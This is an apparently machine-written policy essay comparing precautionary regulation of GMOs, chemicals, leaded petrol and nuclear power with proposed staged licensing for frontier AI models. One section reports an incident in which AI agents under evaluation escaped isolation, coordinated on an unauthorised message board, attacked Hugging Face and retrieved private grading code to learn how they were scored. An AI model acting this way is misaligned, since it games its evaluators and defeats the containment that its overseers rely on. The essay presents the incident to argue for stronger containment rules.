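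The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) applies a "step by step" principle outside the laboratory. A company may loosen containment and increase the scale of a release only if the results of the earlier steps indicate that the next one is safe. Suppose a company wants to sell a modified maize that resists a fungus. It first asks a national authority for permission to run a field trial, and submits a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The authority has 90 days to answer, excluding time spent waiting for the company's replies, and the company may not plant anything without written consent. If new information about the risks emerges, the authority can change the conditions or end the trial.

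The company must report the results and include them in its application to sell the maize, along with results from any trials abroad. No GMO can qualify for sale without satisfactory field tests in the kinds of ecosystem its use could affect. If the company later wants to use the maize for another purpose, it has to apply again. Authorities can ask for less information about types of GMO they know well, but the company still needs their written consent.

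Each step produces information while the company can still stop, which preserves the option value that Arrow and Fisher described. But a small trial may not show what will happen when thousands of farmers grow the crop in their own way. In the late 1990s the British government paid for a much larger test.

### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

Seed companies wanted to sell British farmers beet, maize and oilseed rape that tolerated powerful weedkillers, so that farmers could spray the growing crop and kill almost every other plant in the field. Small experiments had found little or no ecological effect from the modified trait itself. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, was more worried about the spraying, because insects feed on weeds and birds feed on the insects.

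The research began in April 1999. Squire, a member of the research team, describes the design in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*. The researchers split each field in two, with a modified variety in one half and a conventional one in the other. Farmers managed the conventional half as usual and followed the manufacturer's advice for the modified half. The team calculated that it needed 60 to 75 fields per crop to detect an effect despite differences in weather and soil. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which reuses the data, gives a total of 266 fields, though totals in other papers differ slightly.

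| Crop | Fields | Weeds in the modified half | What advisers told the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 68 | More | Allow it if farmers grow it as in the trials |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Fewer | Do not allow it under the tested spraying regime |
| Beet | 66 | Fewer | Do not allow it under the tested spraying regime |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Fewer broad-leaved weeds, more grasses | Results came a year after the main decision |

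The timing of the spraying explains most of the difference. Farmers usually spray conventional beet and spring rape around sowing, so weeds that emerge later can still grow and set seed. With the modified varieties, farmers could kill those later weeds too. The result was the opposite in maize because the conventional half received even more effective weedkillers, such as atrazine. Firbank (2006) found that the soil held more weed seeds two years after modified maize, and fewer after modified spring rape. After beet, the difference had mostly disappeared by the second year, for unknown reasons. Farmers Weekly's *Final GM crop trial shows wildlife gap* reported the winter rape results in March 2005.

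The government's advisory committee on GMO releases warned in January 2004 that growing the beet and spring rape in this way would probably harm farmland birds, according to Times Higher Education's *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial* (2004). Two months later, the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that Britain would oppose growing either crop anywhere in the EU under the tested regime. According to Hansard (2004), she accepted the maize provided that farmers grew it as in the trials or in some other harmless way, and that the company submitted new evidence if it wanted to renew its EU consent, which expired in October 2006.

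The second condition was a response to a serious objection. The modified maize had done well in comparison with maize treated with atrazine, which the EU was phasing out. Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid and wanted no commercial planting before a new trial, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). Beckett replied that a reassessment in *Nature* had found the result still valid. Andrew George, a Liberal Democrat, asked why the government did not wait for the new evidence. His question was reasonable, since researchers could study the replacement weedkillers on conventional maize without anyone growing the modified kind. But maize has no wild relatives in Britain and rarely survives the winter there, so the government could have stopped cultivation later with little lasting harm. The same decision would have been harder to defend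 for oilseed rape, which can persist for years.

No farmer ever grew the maize commercially. Its developer, Bayer, abandoned it on 31 March 2004 because the government's constraints made the crop "economically non viable", according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004).

The evaluations are still a good model for testing a technology before general use. The researchers chose the number of fields in advance, and they tested the crop together with the spraying, which turned out to matter most. But three growing seasons were too short to show whether weeds would become resistant or how farmers would change their methods over a decade. Squire also writes that pollen from oilseed rape travelled several kilometres and that stray plants could persist for more than ten years. In 2003 the government asked farmers not to sow rape in former trial fields,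 because many of the new crops might have contained too much modified seed.

### Permits that expire

Under the 2001 directive, a consent to sell a GMO lasts at most ten years. The company must monitor the product for harm, including delayed or unforeseen effects, and the authorities publish the results. If the company learns of a new risk, it must act at once and tell the authority. A member state with new evidence of danger can provisionally ban the product on its own territory. To renew the consent, the company applies at least nine months before it expires and submits the monitoring results. The authority can change any of the conditions at renewal.

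Expiry means the company has to ask for permission again, so officials can reopen the case without first discovering a problem. But the company may keep selling while it waits for an answer, which is how MON810 maize stayed on the market for years after its renewal was due. The quality of monitoring matters too. EFSA has found no evidence of harm in the annual reports on MON810, but it has repeatedly criticised how the maker surveyed farmers.

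The European Commission now wants to abolish expiry for modified micro-organisms other than those in food or feed, a proposal explained in *EU Directive on the Deliberate Release into the Environment*, a briefing from the scientific society Applied Microbiology International. The Commission argues that these products often have short commercial lives, and that renewal burdens companies and officials without adding much safety. Companies would still have to report new risks, and authorities could still act on them. Authorities could waive monitoring for some low-risk micro-organisms. The argument is reasonable for a product that will leave the market in three years, but weaker for one that stays on sale, because without a renewal date officials depend on the company to tell them what has changed.

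REACH shows how unreliable that can be, since companies update only about a tenth of their registrations each year. The Commission had planned to make registrations valid for ten years, so that a company with an outdated dossier would eventually have to improve it or stop selling. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that the Commission would not propose its revision of REACH. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission's quality-control body had already rejected a first version in September 2025, and changes to the registration procedure now appear to have been dropped.

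Roswall said that industry needed certainty and predictability, and that reopening the law would not help. The German chemical industry association agreed and asked for less bureaucracy (Ranger, *EU REACH regulation*, 2026). The Commission can still change technical annexes, for example to demand more data on substances sold in small amounts. Campaign groups opposed the decision and blamed lobbying. One of them, Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 93 meetings between the Commission and industry against 14 with civil society (Food Packaging Forum, *REACH reform suspended*, 2026). The count is evidence of unequal access, but not of whether the revision would have worked.

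The practical difficulty was probably ECHA's capacity to review renewals. With more than 20,000 registered substances, a ten-year limit would have meant over 2,000 renewals a year, and ECHA made only 214 compliance checks in 2025, so most renewals would have been just another completeness check. Even that would have forced companies to look at old dossiers, so dropping the limit altogether seems a mistake. The Commission could have applied it only to substances sold in the largest amounts, or to dossiers that had failed an inspection.

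### Australia's graded scheme

Australia's Gene Technology Act has regulated genetically modified organisms since 2001. It prohibits all work with them, including research, unless the work falls into a permitted category. Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, a 2025 article in the University of Western Australia Law Review, is the main comparison of the Act with AI law.

Exempt work uses basic laboratory methods and needs no licence if researchers keep the organisms contained. Notifiable low-risk work takes place in certified facilities after a biosafety committee at the university or company has assessed it. Riskier work and any deliberate release into the environment need a licence from the Gene Technology Regulator, an independent official. The Regulator writes a risk assessment of 40 to 80 pages, consults a technical committee and publishes the reasons for approval. In an emergency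 such as a disease outbreak, a minister can temporarily allow a genetically modified organism on the Regulator's advice.

This division keeps the Regulator's workload manageable. Since 2001 Australia has approved almost 15,000 low-risk activities, while the Regulator has assessed 944 licence applications, or about 40 a year. The 231 biosafety committees must each have at least one outside member, and they report to the Regulator annually. The Regulator has never prosecuted a committee, which could mean that the committees follow the rules or that enforcement is mild.

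Yusoff argues that the EU's AI Act regulates AI too much like a finished consumer product. Many developers assess their own systems, the rules apply mainly once a product reaches the market, and the Act promotes the use of AI as well as safety. Australia's gene technology law also covers development, has protection as its only aim and involves an independent regulator throughout. Yusoff is right about the gap before release, since the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The two laws differ less on the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers have extra duties under the AI Act to evaluate and reduce risk.

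Yusoff, who writes mainly about AI in health care, concedes that the Australian approach would probably slow innovation. In a shorter article, *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, Powles and Yusoff say instead that strict rules save innovation. The best evidence in Yusoff's own article supports the concession. In 2011 Australia stopped requiring licences for many trials of modified cell therapies, and experts credit this with attracting clinical trials, so the old rule had probably deterred some. Still, a scheme that can relax its rules as evidence accumulates is better than one that cannot.

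The larger problem is that licensing every product from Australia's AI companies would overwhelm a regulator used to 40 applications a year. The Australian government estimates that about 650 AI companies have their headquarters in the country. But 40 applications a year would be enough to cover the world's frontier models, if smaller projects needed only a record or an internal review.

### An attack during a test

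In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on its own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

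The attack came from an evaluation, a test that should inform the decision on release, so a law that applied only from release would have applied too late to prevent it. A lawsuit can only follow the damage, as when California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

OpenAI has since introduced something like containment classes for its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says frontier training now has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI wrote them and decides whether it has met them. Containment had failed again in September, when a research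 model gained limited internet access. The company then paused its most advanced training and evaluation until 1 October.

A legal version would require an authority's consent for the riskiest training and tests, as the EU does for class 3 and 4 laboratories. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the developer would have to base the containment on the previous model's abilities and the planned training. Biologists similarly classify a modified microbe by its parent organism and the genes they add. The developer would then raise the containment class if tests during training revealed greater abilities than it had expected.

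A microbe may leak through a faulty filter, but an AI agent can also search for faults in its containment and tell other agents about them. A test with one agent is therefore poor evidence that containment will hold for 1,200, so the developer should test it with as many agents as it plans to run.

### Steps for a frontier model

After training and testing, a developer could widen access in stages. The table suggests what it should have to show before each one.

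| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer should show first | Can it still stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Researchers in a closed system | Containment suits the expected abilities | Yes, if containment holds |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Monitoring catches attempts to evade control, and the weights are secure | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
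| Limited access | Vetted customers, through the developer's servers | Safeguards withstand expert attempts to defeat them | Yes |
| General release | Anyone, through the developer's servers | Limited use has revealed no serious unsolved problem | Yes, but customers lose a service |
| Published weights | Anyone, on their own computers | The model would not enable a catastrophe even without safeguards | No |

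Limited access should be a real trial, in which the developer sets the question, the comparison and the number of users in advance. As in the atrazine dispute, the result may soon mean little if evaluators compare a new model with an older one that is about to leave the market. The permission should cover only what the developer tested, just as British farmers would have had to grow the maize the way it was grown in the trials. If the trial included a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, the developer should not be free to remove it afterwards.

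Even a good trial can miss rare misuse. If none of 10,000 customers seriously misuses a model, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 people among 100 million users. Vetted customers are also less likely to be criminals than members of the public are. Limited access is therefore better for finding faults in the model and its safeguards than for estimating how many people will abuse it, so monitoring has to continue after general release.

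Monitoring should work better for AI than for crops while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can keep records of use, search them for attacks and block an account within minutes, whereas a seed company has to ask farmers what they have noticed. The law would have to limit who may read private conversations and how long the company may keep them.

A ten-year permit would be far too long. Most frontier models go out of use sooner, but an old model can become more dangerous while still on sale, because people find better ways to bring out its abilities or connect it to new tools. A permit of about a year would be reasonable, with an earlier review if someone discovered such a method. Developers of models with a long record of harmless use could get longer permits, and minor updates could skip some of the steps.

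### Why publishing weights comes last

All these controls depend on the developer controlling access to the model, which it can no longer do once it publishes the weights. A permit could still expire, but copies of the model would keep working. Because the authority could not undo the release, it would have to assess in advance everything people might later learn to do with the model.

Publishing a model still has considerable benefits. Outside researchers can examine it closely, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to another company. For most models, these benefits probably outweigh the danger. For a frontier model, a period of general release on the developer's servers would give the authority useful evidence before publication, which is irreversible. Waiting would achieve less if a rival had already published an equally capable model.

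If criminals steal a model's weights while only the developer's staff are using it, and then post them online, the public has the model before the authority has any evidence from limited access or general release. Protection against theft should therefore be a condition of training a frontier model.

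## What precaution has cost and what it has prevented

Critics say precaution stops useful products over dangers that never appear, while campaigners often say it is too weak because regulators still act too late. Researchers have tested both claims by counting cases, deaths and money, and have found long delays in dealing with real dangers as well as deaths that caution itself probably caused. Nobody has shown whether delay or excessive caution is more common, because nobody has followed a representative sample of warnings from the beginning.

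### Fifty years of leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency, which gives EU institutions environmental data and advice, published two volumes of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. The studies identify when someone first gave a credible warning about a harmful product or practice, such as asbestos, PCBs or overfishing, and when governments acted. Leaded petrol, covered in the 2013 volume, had one of the longest delays between warning and action.

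| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1921 | Engineers at General Motors discover that a lead compound makes engines run more smoothly |
| 1922 | A scientist at the US Public Health Service warns of a serious danger to public health |
| 1923 | Leaded petrol goes on sale in Ohio |
| 1924 | Five workers die of lead poisoning at a plant in New Jersey |
| 1926 | An expert committee finds no good grounds for a ban but asks for more research |
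| 1965 | The geochemist Clair Patterson reports that Americans carry about 100 times the natural amount of lead |
| 1973 | The EPA orders refiners to reduce the lead in petrol |
| 1996 | The United States bans leaded petrol for road vehicles |
| 2000 | The EU ban takes effect |
| 2021 | Algeria becomes the last country to stop selling it for cars |

The 1926 committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over a few months, too short a time for slow poisoning to show. It wanted public research to continue, but the lead industry paid for most of the later studies. The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued for decades that nobody should restrict lead without proof of harm. After the United States cut the lead in petrol, Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, although manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans.

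The two volumes are good evidence that governments can ignore sound warnings for decades, and they help to explain why. But they cannot show how often warnings are sound, because the editors began with known disasters and looked back for people who had warned of them. If other scientists in 1922 gave equally confident warnings about harmless products, those warnings would not appear in the books.

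Successful precaution is also hard to count, because the harm doesn't happen. Comparing countries can sometimes show what was prevented. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, asked for better safety data and later for an explanation of reports of nerve damage. While she waited, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but the American authorities knew of only 17 cases at home, where the company had handed out trial samples. Kelsey first held up the drug over other safety concerns, but the delay gave doctors time to discover the birth defects.

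### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2001 volume contained no false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, explain that the first editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received no suitable ones. The two researchers and a colleague had by then searched for examples themselves. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, took 88 cases that other writers had called overregulation and checked each against later science. A case counted as a false positive only if the authorities had imposed a measure and there was now at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases passed, all of them American:

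- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided on extra maize planting because it expected a crop disease to return. It didn't.
- In 1976 the government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which it wrongly believed could cause cancer in people.
- The Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and makes food last longer.

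In about a third of the 88 cases, the researchers found that the danger was real, and in another third the science was unsettled. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, cases where critics had considered only one of a product's dangers, and cases where reducing one risk would increase another. Nitrites in bacon, for example, can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978 American officials kept nitrites legal but lowered the permitted amount and required an additive, such as a form of vitamin C, that stops the carcinogens from forming. Nitrite levels in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of their earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

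Hansen and Tickner's figures do not support their broad conclusion that fear of false positives is misplaced. The 88 cases came mostly from four works by other writers and are not a random sample of regulations. Including the unsettled third may also make the rate of false alarms look too low. Among the cases with a clear answer, four were false alarms and about 29 were real dangers, which puts the rate at 12%. The evidence on some unsettled cases has since moved towards safety. Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones as unsettled, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause brain tumours.

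The definition also tests only whether a danger existed, not whether the response was worth its cost, so an expensive rule against a small but real danger would never count as a false positive. The researchers classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most American forests were not known to have suffered. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, adds that the researchers sometimes treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and disputed statistical links as proven causes. He argues that by those criteria even a nonexistent risk could be classed as real.

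False alarms are probably also harder to discover than missed dangers, which leave victims. Once a harmless product is banned, companies have little reason to pay for the studies that would clear it, and nobody can list the products that companies never developed because they expected a ban. The review shows that many famous examples of overregulation are weaker than critics suggest, but the rate of false alarms remains unknown. Whether precaution is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

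### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

The review also rejected the claim that the United States had overreacted when it stopped building nuclear plants. It cited radioactive waste and rising costs as well as accidents, but it did not estimate how many people died from the fossil fuels that utilities burned instead. Economists have since studied a similar decision in Japan.

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japanese reactors closed one by one for inspection and could not restart without approval. By May 2012 none was running. Utilities burned more fossil fuel, and electricity became more expensive, especially in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. It estimates about 1,280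 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the total would be roughly 4,600.

A Cato Institute (2020) brief on the research compares this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projected 130 from radiation, and suggests that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. But the evacuation was also a precaution, and it accounts for about 90% of the accident's estimated toll. Nobody knows exactly how many people would have died of radiation if everyone had stayed.

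The comparison also doesn't show whether the government was right to close the other reactors, because closing them could only prevent future accidents. If another accident would also have killed about 1,360 people, the closures would have prevented more deaths than they caused only if Japan could otherwise have expected more than three such accidents in four years, which is hardly plausible. If the worst case was an accident near Tokyo that killed 100,000 people, a chance of about 5% over those years would have been enough. The closures therefore look like a mistake unless officials had good reason to fear an accident much worse than Fukushima. The abstract of the study's 2021 version, published in the *Journal of Health Economics*, no longer includes the comparison.

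People used less electricity partly because prices rose and partly because the government asked them to save it, with different targets for different regions. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that these campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. Motives other than money explained most of the reduction in electricity use. Officials could probably have prevented some of these deaths even with the reactors closed, for example by telling elderly people to keep cool and asking factories to save more. But the closures still caused the shortage, and the two studies together are strong evidence that taking away a service people depend on can cause deaths.

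### Golden Rice

The most serious charge against the rules on modified crops concerns Golden Rice, which is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene in its grains. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year and leaves many more vulnerable to infection. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) calculated that India lost about 1.4 million life years over a decade because approval of the rice was delayed. That figure combines years lost to early death with years of illness or disability.

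The health estimate was based on a pessimistic forecast in which the rice would save 204,000 life years annually, about 9% of what India loses to vitamin A deficiency. That makes 2.04 million life years over ten years, or 1.4 million after discounting future years at 3% annually. Even with each life year valued at only $500, the expected benefits exceeded the costs of introducing the rice by $2.76 billion.

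Wesseler and Zilberman then used option value, the idea from Arrow and Fisher, to ask what could justify the delay. Suppose the government fears that approval will bring a further, irreversible cost. It sees a 50% chance that this fear is unfounded and expects to find out after ten years on average. By waiting, it keeps only about 39% of the net benefit, because it may never approve the rice and will otherwise approve it late. Immediate approval is therefore better unless the feared cost exceeds the other 61%, or $1.7 billion.

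This sum is more accurately a measure of how large the feared harm would have to be to make the delay rational, though the researchers treat it as a measure of the opponents' power over the government. The calculation cannot show that opponents caused the delay, because the result would be the same if the rice had not been ready.

Critics of the estimate say that is what happened. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that farmers could have started growing Golden Rice in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call this assumption "silly" in Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). In 2017, the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, said it still had to breed the trait into suitable Asian varieties and show that eating the rice improved people's vitamin A levels. The Ecologist's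 *Golden rice* reports that after more than 14 years of breeding, the best varieties still yielded less than otherwise identical rice. The first version contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and researchers first announced a line with about twenty times as much in 2005.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready in 2002, and that regulation slowed the breeding itself. Authorities approve each insertion of genes, called an event, separately. Inserting the genes into many varieties at once would have created many events, and getting each one approved would have cost too much, so developers chose one event and crossed it into local varieties one after another.

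This is a good argument that regulation caused some of the delay, but it doesn't justify the 2002 starting date. Nobody knows when Golden Rice would have been ready under lighter rules, and starting in 2007 would halve the undiscounted loss. The estimate is best read as what India would have lost if a working product had existed in 2002. Stone and Glover also doubt how much good the rice would do in the Philippines, where ordinary nutrition programmes have halved the rate of vitamin A deficiency among children. That objection is weaker for India, where deficiency was far more widespread.

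More recent delays in the Philippines are easier to blame on precaution. PhilRice, the government's rice research institute, got a permit for commercial growing in July 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked it, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The court stopped a product that regulators had already approved, using almost the same words that the Rio Declaration uses to say that uncertainty should not delay protection. In December 2025 the order was still in force while the Supreme Court reviewed the case. Regulators have continued to approve other crops. In April 2026 they cleared a modified rice with extra iron and zinc for commercial growing, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology.

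### The bill for REACH

Estimates of REACH's value compare fairly well-known costs with very uncertain benefits. In 2003 the European Commission predicted that the law would cost chemical companies and their customers €2.8–5.2 billion in total. As an illustration, it put the possible health benefits at about €50 billion over 30 years, assuming that chemicals cause 1% of all disease and that REACH would prevent a tenth of it. If REACH prevented only a hundredth of that disease, the benefits would be about €5 billion, which might not cover the costs.

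In 2018 the Commission reported that registration had already cost €2.3–2.6 billion, more than it had forecast. It still expected much larger benefits, perhaps €100 billion over 25 to 30 years, but this too was a projection, not a count of illnesses avoided.

The evidence for individual restrictions is stronger, because officials estimate how many people a substance harms before they limit it. ECHA estimated the costs of the restrictions proposed between 2016 and 2020 at about €0.5 billion a year and their measurable health benefits at €2.1 billion. These are forecasts too, and the agency has an interest in showing that its work is useful. But they suggest that REACH's restrictions are worthwhile, and that a better criticism is that there are too few of them and they take too long.

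REACH has not clearly reduced innovation. In surveys for the Commission in 2012 and 2015, companies said they had moved research staff to compliance work, though some said the new data had helped them find uses for their products or safer substitutes. Earlier law required testing once a company sold just 10 kilograms a year of a new chemical, but exempted about 100,000 chemicals already on the market in 1981. This gave companies a reason to keep using old chemicals that nobody had tested. REACH removed most of that incentive by applying the same tonnage thresholds to new and old chemicals.

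Small firms have a stronger complaint, because they spread the cost of the data over fewer sales. If the data for a substance in the lowest tonnage band cost €50,000, a company selling 10 tonnes a year would pay €5 per kilogram in the first year, while one selling 2 tonnes would pay €25. ECHA gives small firms large discounts on its fees, but the data usually cost more than the fee, and a small firm may have to buy access to the data from a bigger competitor.

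### Is Europe more cautious than America?

Europe wrote the precautionary principle into its treaties, so if precaution paralysed whole economies, the effect should be easiest to see there. But Europe has not been consistently stricter than the United States. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Wiener, Rogers and two colleagues, compares the two using detailed case studies and a random sample of 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000. Between 1970 and 2004 they were about equally strict on average, though Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States in the later years.

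The averages hide large differences between risks. Europe was more cautious about genetically modified crops and hormones in beef. The United States acted earlier on leaded petrol, was stricter about fine soot in the air, and did more to keep mad cow disease out of donated blood. The political scientist David Vogel argues in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that Europe did become stricter than the United States after about 1990. He concentrates on prominent disputes, where differences are most likely to attract attention, so the random sample is a better guide to regulation as a whole. Vogel may still be right about the disputes that matter most to the public.

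The sample ends before REACH took effect, so it cannot show whether Europe has since become the stricter regulator. But it shows that a government's official support for the precautionary principle is a poor guide to how strictly it regulates a particular product. It also makes it hard to blame the principle for differences in economic growth during those years.

### The same dispute over AI

Even before the current generation of AI models, critics argued that precaution in AI policy leads to paralysis. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argue that most innovations do far more good than harm, so governments should let them proceed and deal with problems as they arise.

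The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) that regulators who face an unfamiliar technology tend to guard against the dangers of an older one. Its example is the laws that made a man with a red flag walk in front of every motor car. Lawmakers knew about runaway horses, so they limited speed, which was the car's main advantage. The laws also gave pedestrians a false sense of security and little reason to learn how to behave around faster traffic. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) says that current AI rules make the same mistake because they suit earlier data-driven systems and not large language models. It recommends rules for specific applications.

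The red flag law supports part of this argument. The British Parliament wrote it in 1865 for heavy steam engines, and it was still restricting cars thirty years later. But governments also made the opposite mistake with cars when they let companies put lead in petrol for half a century, despite a warning before the first sale. Thalidomide is a counterexample to the claim that precautions protect only against known dangers.

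Rules for specific applications would work well for some AI risks, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot that a hospital has bought. They would work less well when the danger comes from a model's general abilities. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon can seek it from a general-purpose model instead of a product approved for a specific use.

Supporters of stricter rules reply that AI's worst outcomes are of a different kind. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, for example, base their argument on the possibility of human extinction. Dealing with problems as they arise works only if the first serious problem is small enough to recover from. Lead poisoning did enormous damage, but it built up slowly, and exposure fell when governments acted. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, governments might not have time to act.

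This distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. American officials also feared a catastrophe when they prepared for swine flu in 1976. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919, and every known new strain had caused a major epidemic. The officials spent $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people, and some people died as a result. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. The size of the possible disaster justified preparing for it, but officials still needed to compare ways of preparing.

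Some of the disagreement about AI is over which harms matter, a question of values that no count of past false alarms could settle. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare manifestos from people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress, and critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and bias. They warn that each group's certainty about the future narrows the policies it will consider. They examined only one text from each group, so the comparison illustrates the positions but doesn't measure how common they are.

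The numbers from environmental law transfer poorly to AI. Four false alarms in 88 cases can't be used to estimate how often warnings about AI will prove wrong, and the loss of life from delaying Golden Rice depends on one crop and one disease. The causes of some of the mistakes do carry over. The lead industry controlled most of the research on its own product, as AI developers now control most of the data on theirs. Japan's closures show that a regulator has to account for the people who rely on a technology before withdrawing it, which will matter more as hospitals and power companies come to depend on AI.
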